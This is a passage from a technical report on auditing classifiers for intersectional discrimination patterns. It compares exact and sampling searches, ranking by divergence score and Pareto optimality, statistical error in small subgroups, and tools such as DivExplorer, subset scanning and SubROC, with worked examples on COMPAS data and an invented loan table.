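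Following high scores can also lead the sampler away from some patterns. In the invented loan table, the women of group B score −0.4, but sex alone and ethnicity alone both score zero, so the first step does not direct the sampler towards that group. With only two features, the sampler would soon reach the group anyway, provided it had a rule for choosing among zero scores. In a model with many features, it could take a long time to find a pattern whose parts each show little or no discrimination, which is the kind of pattern that fairness gerrymandering produces.

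### Exact counts, lower bounds and certificates

A reported number of patterns is an exact count only if the search scored every candidate or ruled it out with a valid bound. If the search ran out of time or used sampling, the number is a lower bound. For example, the sampler found 751 COMPAS patterns, about a third of the 2,338 that the circuit contains at that threshold.

Showing that a model is δ-fair requires a completed search that finds no patterns. Sampling can find a pattern and so show that a model is not δ-fair, but no number of unsuccessful samples can show that the model is δ-fair. If an auditor draws a million of the 23.4 billion German credit candidates uniformly at random and finds no pattern, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than three candidates in a million are patterns, but there could still be about 70,000 patterns in total. Selvam and colleagues' sampler favours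 high scores instead of drawing uniformly, so even this calculation does not apply to it, and they acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantees.

Uniform sampling is more useful for estimating the number of patterns when they are common. If 18% of the candidates are patterns, as in the naive Bayes model of COMPAS, a sample of 10,000 will usually estimate that share to within one percentage point. An auditor can therefore estimate the number of patterns in a very unfair model with little computation, but certifying a nearly fair model requires an argument that covers every candidate.

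An exact search that stops early can still give a partial certificate if it records its unfinished branches. No candidate can score higher than the best score found so far or the highest bound on any unfinished branch, whichever is larger. In the three-feature example, the search can establish after computing two scores that no candidate exceeds 0.2251, even though it has not yet found a pattern.

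### Exact verification of other kinds of model

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) similarly distinguishes auditing, which looks for a violation, from verification, which proves that there is none. It notes that audits of large models mostly rely on heuristics, while methods that can produce certificates usually only handle models of limited size. Recent work has extended exact methods to several kinds of model, though with other definitions of fairness.

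Tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, are widely used for tabular data. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) calculates the share of possible records whose decision would change if a sensitive feature changed. Choosing one path through each tree defines a box of records that all get the same output. A solver looks for pairs of boxes that lead to different decisions and contain records differing only in sensitive features. The method adds up the sizes of the affected regions, and at any point it can give guaranteed lower and upper limits on the final share.

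With 50 trees of depth three, there are up to 8^50 combinations of paths, a number with 46 digits. The program still found an exact answer within ten minutes in all 25 test settings, while the best of three versions of an older approach did so in nine settings. The number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble, so exact answers may be infeasible for larger models.

These experiments also show that an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model has no violations. In one model of law-school records, the exact method found that 0.09% of possible records were affected, but two of four testing programs, which search for violations without guaranteeing to find them, found none in an hour. The 0.09% figure counts every possible record equally, however rare, so it is not the share of real applicants affected.

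*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents a program that calculates guaranteed limits on the rates at which a neural network gives different groups a favourable decision. The program divides the possible inputs into boxes and bounds the network's output in each one. If the bounds settle the decision for a whole box, the program adds the box's probability to the total. Otherwise, it splits the box and tries again. It can therefore prove that one group's rate is at least 0.8 times another's, for an assumed distribution of applicants. In less than a minute, it solved problems that an earlier verifier, FairSquare, could not solve in 15 minutes.

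Verifiers that stop at the first violation give an auditor less information. Akash and colleagues point out that Fairify, an exact tool for neural networks, either certifies a network or returns one counterexample, and cannot identify which counterexamples matter most. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) instead looks for the worst violation. It expresses the choice of subgroup as linear constraints and uses a solver that is guaranteed to find the most unfair subgroup, so if that subgroup is within the limit, all the others are too. The solver can take exponential time, which the paper justifies by citing a result by Kearns and colleagues that no efficient method can solve this auditing problem in general.

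Two other approaches apply directly to probabilistic classifiers. The first is the fairness robustness level of Antonucci and colleagues, described earlier. Trying every combination of sensitive values takes exponentially more work as sensitive features are added, so they instead search for the most probable configuration of a related network. This is often faster but no better in the worst case, and it requires a complete record. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) uses formal logic. Its system restricts the rule that lets a proof add further information about a person, by checking whether the protected feature and the decision are conditionally independent. Such independence corresponds to a score of exactly zero, so it is a stricter requirement than δ-fairness.

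None of these methods checks every partial record, so a model can pass an exact test and still have a discrimination pattern. Suppose a bank uses the model from the three-feature example and approves everyone whose probability is above one half. On complete records, changing the sensitive value never changes the decision, so the model would score perfectly on the measure Zhao and colleagues use. But in context y1, disclosing not-x turns an approval into a refusal, as shown earlier.

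## Which patterns should an auditor look at first?

A completed search can return thousands of patterns, far more than anyone will read. If an auditor starts with the highest absolute scores, the first patterns may cover only tiny groups. In the naive Bayes model that Choi and colleagues trained on the COMPAS data, the top pattern concerns white, married women over 30 among people with probation and pretrial status. Learning the four sensitive values changes the prediction by 0.42, but under the model only 0.02% of people fit this description, or about ten of the 48,834 records.

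Starting with the largest groups doesn't work either, because their scores tend to be low. Choi and colleagues therefore propose the divergence score, which depends on both the discrimination score and the number of people affected. It moves the pattern for married people over 30, with an empty context, to first place. Its discrimination score is only 0.19, but it covers 3.33% of people, about 1,600 records. An auditor could have found this pattern by comparing each combination of sensitive values with the whole population, without looking at any partial records.

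The paper prints both scores as positive numbers, which may be absolute values, so it is unclear whether the model favours or disadvantages these people.

### The divergence score

Imagine altering the model just enough to bring one pattern within the threshold. The alteration may change only how the members of the subgroup (x, y) divide between favourable and unfavourable decisions. The size of the subgroup stays the same, and so do the probabilities of all other records. The divergence score is the size of the smallest such alteration, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution P and the altered one Q:

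KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(record) × log[P(record) / Q(record)].

The sum is over every combination of features and decision, and the logarithms are natural. The sum is zero if the two distributions are identical, so a pair already within the threshold has a divergence score of zero.

Nobody has to search for the best Q, because Choi and colleagues derive a formula for it. Let r be the amount of probability that has to move from unfavourable to favourable decisions within the subgroup. For a pattern with a negative score,

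r = (|Δ| − δ) / (1/P(x, y) − 1/P(y)),

and the divergence score is

P(d, x, y) × log[P(d, x, y) / (P(d, x, y) + r)] + P(not d, x, y) × log[P(not d, x, y) / (P(not d, x, y) − r)].

For a positive score, r has the opposite sign, because the alteration takes favourable decisions away from the subgroup.

Dividing r by P(x, y) gives the change needed in the subgroup's rate of favourable decisions, (|Δ| − δ) / (1 − P(x | y)). The denominator is needed because the subgroup is part of its own context, so raising its rate also raises the average it is compared with. The divergence score is the subgroup's share of the population multiplied by the divergence between its old and new rates.

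In the three-feature example at δ = 0.1, the pattern (not-x, y1) exceeds the threshold by 0.125. Its members make up 31% of their context, so their rate has to rise by 0.125/0.69 = 0.18, from 0.412 to 0.592. That raises the average for context y1 from 0.636 to 0.692 and leaves a gap of 0.1. The subgroup has a probability of 0.068 and a divergence score of 0.0045.

For (not-x, y2), the rate has to rise by only 0.144, from 0.211 to 0.355. But this subgroup has a probability of 0.152, more than twice as high, so its divergence score is 0.0075 and it moves ahead of (not-x, y1). These are all nine patterns at that threshold:

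| Pattern | Score | Probability | Divergence score | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not-x in context y2 | −0.189 | 0.152 | 0.0075 | yes |
| not-x in context y1 | −0.225 | 0.068 | 0.0045 | yes |
| not-x in context (y1, not-y2) | −0.167 | 0.034 | 0.0011 | no |
| x in context y2 | +0.116 | 0.248 | 0.0009 | yes |
| not-x in context (y1, y2) | −0.172 | 0.034 | 0.0008 | no |
| not-x, empty context | −0.109 | 0.440 | 0.0006 | yes |
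| x in context (y1, not-y2) | +0.111 | 0.050 | 0.0001 | no |
| x in context y1 | +0.100 | 0.152 | below 0.0001 | no |
| not-x in context (not-y1, y2) | −0.100 | 0.118 | below 0.0001 | no |

The order depends on the threshold, since only the excess over δ counts toward the divergence score. At δ = 0.16, (not-x, y1) ranks first again, with a score of 0.0012 against 0.0009 for (not-x, y2). A ranking by divergence score therefore means little unless the auditor also reports δ.

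### Pareto-optimal patterns

An auditor can keep every pattern that is a reasonable compromise between score and probability, instead of combining the two into one number. Selvam and colleagues call a pattern Pareto-optimal if every other pattern has either a lower absolute score or a lower probability. The last column of the table shows the four patterns that qualify: (not-x, y1), (not-x, y2), (x, y2) and not-x alone. From first to last, the score falls and the number of people rises.

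Choi and colleagues write that the patterns with the highest divergence scores are always Pareto-optimal. In the example, this holds for the top two but not for the third, not-x in context (y1, not-y2). Not-x in context (y1, y2) has a slightly higher discrimination score and a slightly higher probability than the third pattern, but a lower divergence score. Its subgroup makes up 25% of its context, compared with 40% for the third pattern, so a smaller change in the subgroup's rate is enough to eliminate the pattern. Choi and colleagues argue that raising the discrimination score while fixing the probability must raise the divergence score, but this is true only if the subgroup's share of its context also stays fixed.

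The Pareto-optimal list can be very short. The circuit that Selvam and colleagues trained on COMPAS had 2,338 patterns at a threshold of 0.05, of which 38 were Pareto-optimal, and 1,164 at 0.1, of which 28 were. (The paper prints the first total as 2,388 in one place.) Raising the threshold only removes entries from the list, because a pattern that beats another on both measures has the higher score and so passes any threshold the other passes. Ten of the 38 patterns must therefore have scores between 0.05 and 0.1. Three seconds of sampling found 27 of the 38.

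Taken literally, the definition can exclude every candidate in a tie. In the invented loan table, three candidates cover the same 50 people, the women of group B, and all have a score of −0.4. None of the three beats the others on score or number of people covered, so none would qualify, although they have the highest score in the table. A program has to keep one of them.

### Minimal and maximal patterns

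A high-ranking pattern may tell an auditor nothing about the patterns further down. Selvam and colleagues therefore define two kinds of pattern that describe whole families:

- A minimal pattern is one whose extensions are all patterns too, while nothing smaller is a pattern. Removing any value brings the score within the threshold, provided at least one sensitive value remains in x.
- A maximal pattern is an incomplete record none of whose extensions is a pattern.

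In the three-feature example, (not-x, y1) is minimal at δ = 0.15. Not-x alone is within the threshold, but adding y1 creates a pattern that persists whatever the person reports about the second feature. At δ = 0.2 the same pattern is maximal, because reporting either y2 or not-y2 brings the score back within the threshold. An auditor would respond to the two findings differently, because asking applicants for more information might remove a maximal pattern but cannot remove a minimal one. Even for a maximal pattern, the extra information may lower the applicant's chances, as reporting not-y2 does for someone with not-x and y1.

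The results for the COMPAS circuit were:

| Threshold δ | Patterns | Maximal | Minimal | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,445 | 170 | 103 | not reported |
| 0.05 | 2,338 | 74 | 10 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 1,164 | 0 | 1 | 28 |

The single minimal pattern at 0.1 concerns unmarried people whose supervision level is low to medium. According to Selvam and colleagues, it represents 512 of the 1,164 patterns, all of which extend it. That number is hard to reconcile with the definition, because the counting rule from the previous section gives 5³ × 3² − 1 = 1,124 extensions if all seven features have two values. They may be counting extensions in some narrower way.

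None of the 74 maximal patterns at 0.05 includes the supervision level. Selvam and colleagues suggest that many people would therefore escape unfair treatment if the model were also given their supervision level. This may be true of the people in those 74 patterns, but adding the supervision level can also create a pattern. Being unmarried is not a pattern at 0.1 on its own, but it becomes one when combined with a low-to-medium supervision level.

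Selvam and colleagues also write that minimal patterns identify the root of the discrimination. A minimal pattern identifies the smallest combination of values after which no further information helps, but it doesn't show how much each value contributes. Shapley values, which the next section covers, divide a score among individual features.

Minimal and maximal patterns can also leave out most of what an auditor needs to know. The example contains very few of either:

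| Threshold δ | Patterns | Minimal | Maximal | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18 | x; not-x | none | 5 |
| 0.05 | 12 | none | none | 5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | none | (x, y2) | 4 |
| 0.15 | 4 | (not-x, y1) | none | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | none | (not-x, y1) | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.1, an auditor who read only these two kinds of pattern would see one case of favouritism towards people with x and miss all six patterns that affect people with not-x. Not-x alone is a pattern at that threshold, so no larger pattern containing it can be minimal. Not-x isn't minimal either, because adding not-y1 lowers its score to 0.045, below the threshold. Minimal patterns summarise a model well when discrimination persists as more of a record is filled in, but badly when it appears and disappears along the way. This is common in naive Bayes because the score depends on how uncertain the decision is.

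### What does the number of patterns mean?

The number of patterns is a poor measure of how unfair a model is because patterns overlap, so a model with 2,000 patterns isn't necessarily twice as unfair as one with 1,000. In the example at δ = 0.1, a person with not-x, y1 and y2 belongs to four of the nine patterns, while someone with not-x, not-y1 and not-y2 belongs to only one.

The number of patterns also grows as features are added, even useless ones. Suppose the model in the example also had a feature for whether each application arrived on an odd or an even day, unrelated to anything else. Each of the nine patterns would become three, one with the day left blank and one for each value, all with the same score. Ten such features would produce 531,441 patterns without changing anybody's prediction. Splitting features into more values can also raise the count.

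Dividing by the number of candidates only partly solves this. The share of candidates that are patterns stays at 50% no matter how many useless non-sensitive features the model has. But adding one useless sensitive feature with two values would raise the number of patterns to 45 and the number of candidates to 144, lowering the share to 31%. The model would look fairer because it had an extra sensitive feature that it didn't discriminate on.

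A count of people is more stable, since adding useless features would not change it. About 74% of people in the example belong to at least one pattern at δ = 0.1, compared with 19% at 0.15 and 7% at 0.2. The count is still crude, because at δ = 0.1 it includes everyone with not-x, even those whose complete records have scores close to zero.

Counts can mislead even when models have the same features. Among the circuits that Selvam and colleagues trained on altered COMPAS data, one had about twice as many patterns as another at a threshold of 0.05, but its highest score was lower. Counts are most useful when they compare models with the same features at the same threshold and are reported with the highest score and the number of people affected.

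### Do these rankings neglect small minorities?

If a ranking takes probability into account, a small group must be treated worse than a large one to rank equally high. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) criticizes this feature of the measure used by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies the gap between a group's approval rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. In the paper's example, a model approves 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The weighted gap is 0.175 if the minority makes up half the population, 0.063 if it makes up a tenth and 0.007 if it makes up a hundredth, although the minority's approval rate is the same each time. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism.

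In the invented loan table, the women of group B and the men of group A are each 20 approvals short. The weighted gap is therefore 20/850 = 0.024 for both, even though the women's approval rate is 20% and the men's is 55%.

At a threshold of 0.01, the divergence score is 0.021 for the women of group B and 0.006 for the men of group A, so it ranks the women higher. For small changes, the divergence between two rates grows roughly with the square of their difference. A group a quarter the size of another therefore ranks about level with it if the two start from similar rates and the smaller group's rate needs to change by twice as much. This makes the objection weaker against the divergence score than against the weighted gap. But if two groups have the same rates and make up the same share of their contexts, and one is a tenth the size of the other, its divergence score is also a tenth of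 the other's.

Selvam and colleagues reply that unfairness is as undesirable for a minority as for a majority, but that patterns with very low probability are too specific to be useful in an audit. The second point is convincing for the top COMPAS pattern, which matches about ten records. The naive Bayes model calculated the pattern's score by multiplying likelihood ratios learned from all white people, all married people and so on, so the score is weak evidence of how those ten or so people were treated.

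The reply is less convincing for groups that are small only as a percentage. If a model handles ten million applications, 0.02% of them is 2,000 people. Groups defined by a combination of features are also bound to be small. Seven features with two values each divide a population into 128 groups, which average less than 0.8% each. A method meant to find discrimination against such groups should not exclude them for being small.

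Statistics gives a stronger argument for taking size into account. Kearns and colleagues point out that no imperfect classifier can be fair to every possible subgroup, because it is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) gives a simpler example from clustering. A subgroup of one person always falls entirely into one cluster, so it can show a very large gap however good the clustering is. Weighting by size reduces that person's influence to 1/n in a dataset of n people.

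A group can also be too small for a test to call it disadvantaged, even if every member is refused. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how high a group's refusal rate must be to pass the test. If a bank refuses half of all applicants, four refusals out of four would happen by chance one time in 16, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Five out of five would be significant. If the bank refuses 80% of applicants, a group in which everyone is refused needs at least 14 members for the result to be significant.

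But these arguments apply to estimates from data. An auditor who has the model can calculate its score for ten people as exactly as for 1,600, because the score is a property of the model. The model's probabilities may not describe real people correctly, but this matters more when the auditor wants to draw conclusions about the world than when they want to know how the software will treat an applicant.

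Foulds and colleagues remove the weighting. Their measure, differential fairness, limits the ratio between any two groups' probabilities of the same outcome. In the loan table, the largest ratio is 0.70/0.20 = 3.5, regardless of how few women of group B apply. But each group then needs enough data of its own. They stabilise the estimates for small groups by adding a fixed amount to every count, but *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* warns that with many protected attributes, this added amount determines the result. That paper uses size-weighted measures instead, though it concedes that this approach is inadequate because it neglects groups with little data.

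Another common solution is to set a minimum group size. Pedreschi and colleagues ranked rules from the German credit data by two measures: the difference from everyone in the context, and the ratio of approval rates. When each rule needed a support of at least 2%, or 20 people, the two lists were nearly the same. At 0.5%, the lists shared half their entries only when each contained at least 500 rules. A high minimum therefore makes the ranking less dependent on the choice of measure, but it also excludes small groups. In the version of the Adult dataset they used, 2% is 976 people, and they expect discrimination to occur in much smaller groups.

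*KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, flags groups below its minimum size instead of testing them, and does not treat the lack of a test as evidence that no disparity exists. An auditor of discrimination patterns could similarly rank the larger subgroups by divergence score and list the small ones separately, with their scores and the number of people in each.

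## How can patterns be measured when only data or predictions are available?

The exact searches described earlier need a model that can give a probability for any partial record. Most deployed classifiers accept only complete records, and many auditors have only a list of people and the decisions they received.

In both situations, an auditor can estimate the discrimination score by counting. The share of favourable decisions among people who match x and y estimates P(d | x, y), and the share among everyone who matches y estimates P(d | y). If the classifier returns probabilities, the auditor averages those instead. Calculating the score from a joint distribution also involves averaging over missing features, but here the weights come from the people in the dataset, so the result depends on how many people it contains.

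### How many people does an estimate need?

If a share p of n randomly sampled people got the favourable decision, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near 0.5, this gives:

| People in the subgroup | Margin |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 385 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

The margin on the score is a little smaller, because the subgroup is part of the context it is compared with. If the two rates are similar and the subgroup makes up a share s of its context, the margin is multiplied by √(1 − s). For 100 people who make up 30% of their context, the margin is about 0.08. A threshold of 0.05 is of little use for such a group, because even if the true score were zero, the estimate would exceed the threshold almost one time in four.

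The three-feature example has the same problem. About 68 of 1,000 people drawn from that model would have not-x and y1, and the estimate of their score, −0.225, would have a margin of error of 0.09. An auditor could conclude that disclosing not-x lowers the probability, but not that the score is beyond the threshold of 0.2. Reducing the margin of error to 0.025, the amount by which the true score exceeds the threshold, would require a sample of nearly 15,000 people.

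Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found this difficulty in audits that query a model one person at a time. Their test compares the hypothesis that the gap between two groups is within a tolerance δ with the hypothesis that it is larger. After each answer, the test calculates how much better the data fit one hypothesis than the other, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Audits of models with gaps near the tolerance often reached no verdict within a realistic number of queries. Seeing the model's probabilities instead of its decisions sometimes shortened an audit, but helped little near the tolerance.

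### False discoveries

Testing many subgroups produces false alarms. The COMPAS candidates describe 2,160 distinct groups of people, so even if a model treated everyone alike, about 108 groups would look significantly different at the usual 5% level.

Searching for the largest gap makes this worse, because it selects the estimates that chance has exaggerated most. If a lender approves half of all applicants at random and an auditor examines 1,000 separate subgroups of 100 people each, the largest gap will typically be about 0.17. That exceeds every threshold Choi and colleagues used in their experiments.

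Requiring a minimum support removes the noisiest estimates. With 1,000 people in each subgroup instead of 100, the largest gap due to chance falls to about 0.05. But a minimum support also excludes the small groups in which discrimination may be most severe (see the previous section).

Another remedy is to search one part of the data and test the best few subgroups on the rest. The second estimate is free of the exaggeration because the held-out people played no part in the selection. However, the search and the test each use less data than the full dataset contains.

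An auditor can also require stronger evidence in each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a level of about 0.00002 for 2,160 groups. This makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real differences. Methods that control the false discovery rate are less strict because they limit only the expected share of false alarms among the reported subgroups. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method does this even when the tests depend on each other, as they do here because subgroups overlap.

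### DivExplorer and Shapley contributions

DivExplorer is a program that measures every subgroup above a minimum support. In *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021) extended its method from classifiers to rankings. They define a subgroup's divergence as its average outcome minus the average for the whole dataset. The outcome can be a decision, an error or the value of a place in a ranking. For example, if a university admits the top k applicants, each admitted applicant counts as 1 and everyone else as 0, so a subgroup's divergence is its admission rate minus the overall rate.

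The program uses frequent-pattern mining, which discards all extensions of a subgroup once too few people match it. It adds up the outcomes while it counts the people, and can process 100,000 subgroups in about a dozen seconds. Such methods work best when the number of possible feature combinations is fairly small, according to *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025).

On the COMPAS data, Pastor and colleagues set a minimum support of about 100 people per subgroup. Among people who did not reoffend, the risk score wrongly labelled 9% overall as likely to reoffend, but 68% of men under 25 with more than three prior offences. The paper reports a t-value of 6.1, the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error is about 0.10. A rate estimated from roughly two dozen people would have a standard error of that size. The rate can rest on so few people because the minimum support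 counts everyone in a subgroup, while this error rate uses only those who did not reoffend.

Divergence always compares a subgroup with the whole dataset, so it can miss a discrimination pattern. In the three-feature example, people with not-x and y1 have a probability of 0.412, which is 0.212 above the overall 0.2. An auditor looking for disadvantaged subgroups would pass over them, although disclosing not-x costs them more than 22 points. The remedy is to subtract the divergence of the context:

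Δ(x, y) = divergence(x, y) − divergence(y).

Everyone in the subgroup also belongs to the context, so if the subgroup meets the minimum support, the context does too. The program's output therefore already contains both numbers.

Pastor and colleagues use Shapley values, which come from game theory, to divide a subgroup's divergence among its feature values. The program adds the values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one causes. For (not-x, y1) there are two orders:

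| Order | Change from not-x | Change from y1 |
|---|---|---|
| not-x first | −0.109 | +0.321 |
| y1 first | −0.225 | +0.436 |
| Average | −0.167 | +0.379 |

The two averages add up to the divergence of 0.212. The two changes from adding not-x are also its discrimination scores in the empty context and in context y1. So the Shapley contribution of a sensitive value is an average of its discrimination scores over the contexts that the rest of the subgroup can form. In the invented loan table, the women of group B have a divergence of −0.4, and sex and ethnicity each contribute −0.2, although each has a score of zero on its own.

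The paper also applies the method to first-year grades in a survey of 21,791 law students. Black men with low entrance-exam scores had the largest negative divergence, −1.03 on a normalised scale. Race contributed most of this divergence, the exam score contributed a small part, and sex contributed almost nothing. These results describe the students' grades, not a classifier's decisions, and they do not show what caused the difference.

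### Size-weighted gaps and the difficulty of auditing

Kearns and colleagues weight a subgroup's gap in approval rates by the subgroup's share of the population. A classifier passes if the weighted gap is at most γ for every subgroup in a chosen class. They define subgroups using only protected attributes, and the auditor may not know which other features exist, so in this report's terms the test covers only the empty context.

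Weighting gaps by subgroup size makes them manageable to estimate. With d yes/no attributes there are at least 2^d subgroups, but the number of people needed to estimate all the weighted gaps to within ε grows only in proportion to d/ε². The guarantee is weak for small groups, however. If the weighted gap of a group that makes up 1% of the population is off by 0.005, its actual gap may be off by 0.5.

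Finding the worst subgroup is harder. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than guessing when no available rule may be perfect. In their proof, the labels are the classifier's decisions, and the rule must predict them from the protected attributes alone.

Suppose the classifier approves half the population, and a subgroup with a lower approval rate has a weighted gap of γ. A rule that predicts refusal for the subgroup's members and approval for everyone else then has an accuracy of ½ + 2γ. Conversely, if a rule predicts the classifier's decisions with an accuracy of ½ + 2γ, the group it predicts will be refused has a weighted gap of γ. A method for finding unfair subgroups can therefore be used to find predictive rules, and vice versa.

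Their example of fairness gerrymandering is a classifier that approves only black men and white women. Black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below average, so their weighted gap is 0.125. A rule that refuses black women and approves everyone else matches the classifier's decisions for everyone except white men, which is 75% of the population. A rule based on sex alone or race alone matches them only half the time.

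Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can quickly solve every case of this learning problem, and therefore of auditing, even when the subgroups are simple combinations of yes/no attributes. But ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data, and Kearns and colleagues used regression to audit models with 18 protected attributes. If such a method finds a predictive rule, the auditor can check the corresponding subgroup directly, but an unfair subgroup may still exist even if the method finds no rule.

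### Subset scanning

Subset scanning looks for the group of people whose outcomes depart most from what an auditor would expect. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, used it to find subgroups for which a model's probabilities are wrong. Their score compares two hypotheses: that the predicted odds are correct for everyone, and that the true odds in one subgroup are q times the predicted odds. For outcomes yᵢ (0 or 1) and predictions pᵢ, the score of a subgroup is

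max over q of [log q × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ)].

A subgroup may combine several values of the same feature, such as two of five age bands. Four features with five values each give almost a million subgroups. To avoid checking them all, the program chooses the values for one feature at a time while holding the others fixed. A mathematical property of the score lets the program sort the feature's values and check only a few subsets of them. It then moves to the next feature, and stops when no change raises the score.

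To account for false discoveries, the program simulates many datasets in which the model's predictions are correct and repeats the search on each. The p-value is the share of simulated searches whose best score is at least as high as the best score on the real data. Each simulated search also picks its most extreme subgroup, so the p-value adjusts for picking the most extreme subgroup in the real data.

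Zhang and Neill applied the scan to 6,172 people in the COMPAS data. They first fitted a model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS risk score, then added the number of prior offences because the scan showed that the model did not properly account for it. The improved model still underestimated reoffending among men under 25, predicting a rate of 0.50 when the observed rate was 0.60. It overestimated reoffending among 202 women charged with misdemeanours in half of the risk categories, with a predicted rate of 0.38 and an observed rate of 0.21. The scan found no significant errors by race.

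Kearns and colleagues object that searching over all possible subgroups creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. The simulations address the multiple-testing problem. On overfitting, Zhang and Neill report that the errors had the same direction in the held-out half of each dataset but were smaller.

This scan requires true outcomes, which the discrimination score doesn't use. *Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups* (Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the expected value is the overall rate. If an auditor enters decisions as the outcomes, that version finds groups whose approval rate differs from the overall rate. The scan's score then simplifies to the number of people in the group multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group's rate and the overall rate, so it is closely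 related to the divergence score. In the loan table, the scan's score is 16.7 for the 50 women of group B and 2.1 for the 400 men of group A.

Like the sampler described earlier, the search can miss groups such as the women of group B because it changes one feature at a time. But if it starts with women, the next step finds group B, so Tadesse and colleagues restart the search several times from random subgroups.

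One version of the scan in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) first estimates each person's expected outcome from the model's prediction and the person's other features, assuming that the protected attribute adds no further information. It then looks for protected subgroups whose outcomes differ from this expectation.

### SubROC and support thresholds

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) shows how many striking subgroups fail a proper test. Its program searches for subgroups in which a model ranks people badly. One of its measures is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The program can weight a subgroup's shortfall in AUC by the subgroup's size and its balance of positive and negative cases.

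The researchers split each dataset into four equal parts, for training, searching, testing and evaluation. To test a subgroup, they drew 1,000 random sets of people, each matching the subgroup's size and balance, and counted how many had as large a shortfall. They then applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. The table compares a basic search, which ignores size and balance, with the full method. Its sizes and shortfalls are averages over the top five subgroups.

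| Dataset | Records | Basic: size | Basic: shortfall | Basic: significant | Full: size | Full: shortfall | Full: significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 25 | 0.95 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 0.05 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 27 | 0.92 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 0.06 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 22 | 0.83 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 0.16 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 24 | 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 0.12 | 38 of 100 |
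| Approval | 690 | 29 | 0.64 | 0 of 5 | – | – | 0 of 41 |

The basic search returned groups barely above the minimum size of 20, with huge shortfalls that almost never passed the test. The full method found much larger groups with modest shortfalls, many of which passed. In the smallest dataset none passed, perhaps only because a quarter of 690 records is too few to establish a difference.

SubROC also uses upper bounds to shorten its search, as the exact searches described earlier do. On the Census data, the bounds cut one search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes, but in other settings they saved little time or made the search slower.

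Any weighting by size fixes how much a group's size can make up for a smaller gap. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, instead let the analyst set a minimum size and then look for the group with the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the overall distribution. They also show that weighting doesn't remove noise. In a simulation, they compared a group that really deviated with a group almost twice as large that did not. With 30 people sampled from the group that deviated, the size-weighted score ranked the larger group first more than 20% of the time.

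Their main theorem assumes that the population divides into regions, called atoms, within which everyone has the same distribution of outcomes. For any minimum size, there is a best group made up of whole atoms plus part of at most one other. This is because mixing atoms makes a group more like the average. If a group contains only part of each of two atoms, it is always possible to swap members from one atom for people from the other without reducing the deviation.

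In the loan table, the most deviant group of at least 50 people is the women of group B. If the minimum is raised to 100, the most deviant group is those women plus any 50 men of group A, with a combined approval rate of 37.5%. This larger group solves the mathematical problem, but it isn't a discrimination pattern, because no combination of sex and ethnicity describes it.

To apply the theorem, Yang and colleagues estimate the atoms with a decision tree and choose among them step by step, since finding the best choice is NP-hard. They tested five minimum group sizes on 19 datasets and measured the deviation on held-out data. Their method did best in 78 of the 95 cases. Part of this lead comes from the scoring, which gave the other methods zero whenever they returned no large enough group. The experiments used numerical outcomes such as house prices, so they don't show how well the method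 finds unfair decisions.

### Choosing whom to ask about

An auditor who can query a classifier can choose which people to query instead of sampling them at random. Estimating the gap between two groups' rates to within 0.05 from random samples takes about 770 people from each group if both rates are near 0.5. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) try to use fewer queries by choosing them actively.

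The auditor wants to estimate the largest difference in approval rates between any two groups. Each query contains one person from every group, and the model's owner reveals only the differences between the decisions. With two groups, the answer is +1, 0 or −1, and its average over all queries equals the gap in approval rates. The auditor starts with a class of rules that could describe these answers and removes each rule that contradicts an answer. If all the remaining rules give the same answer to a query, the auditor can skip it.

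The experiments covered COMPAS with two groups, German credit with four, and a dataset of students. After 1,000 queries, the method's error was generally well below that of direct estimation. Reconstructing the whole model sometimes gave an error of zero, but only when the true model was among the candidates, and it reveals far more about the model to the auditor. On COMPAS, the new method's error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier active method. These are errors in estimating the model's gap over a fixed pool of people, which may not represent the population.

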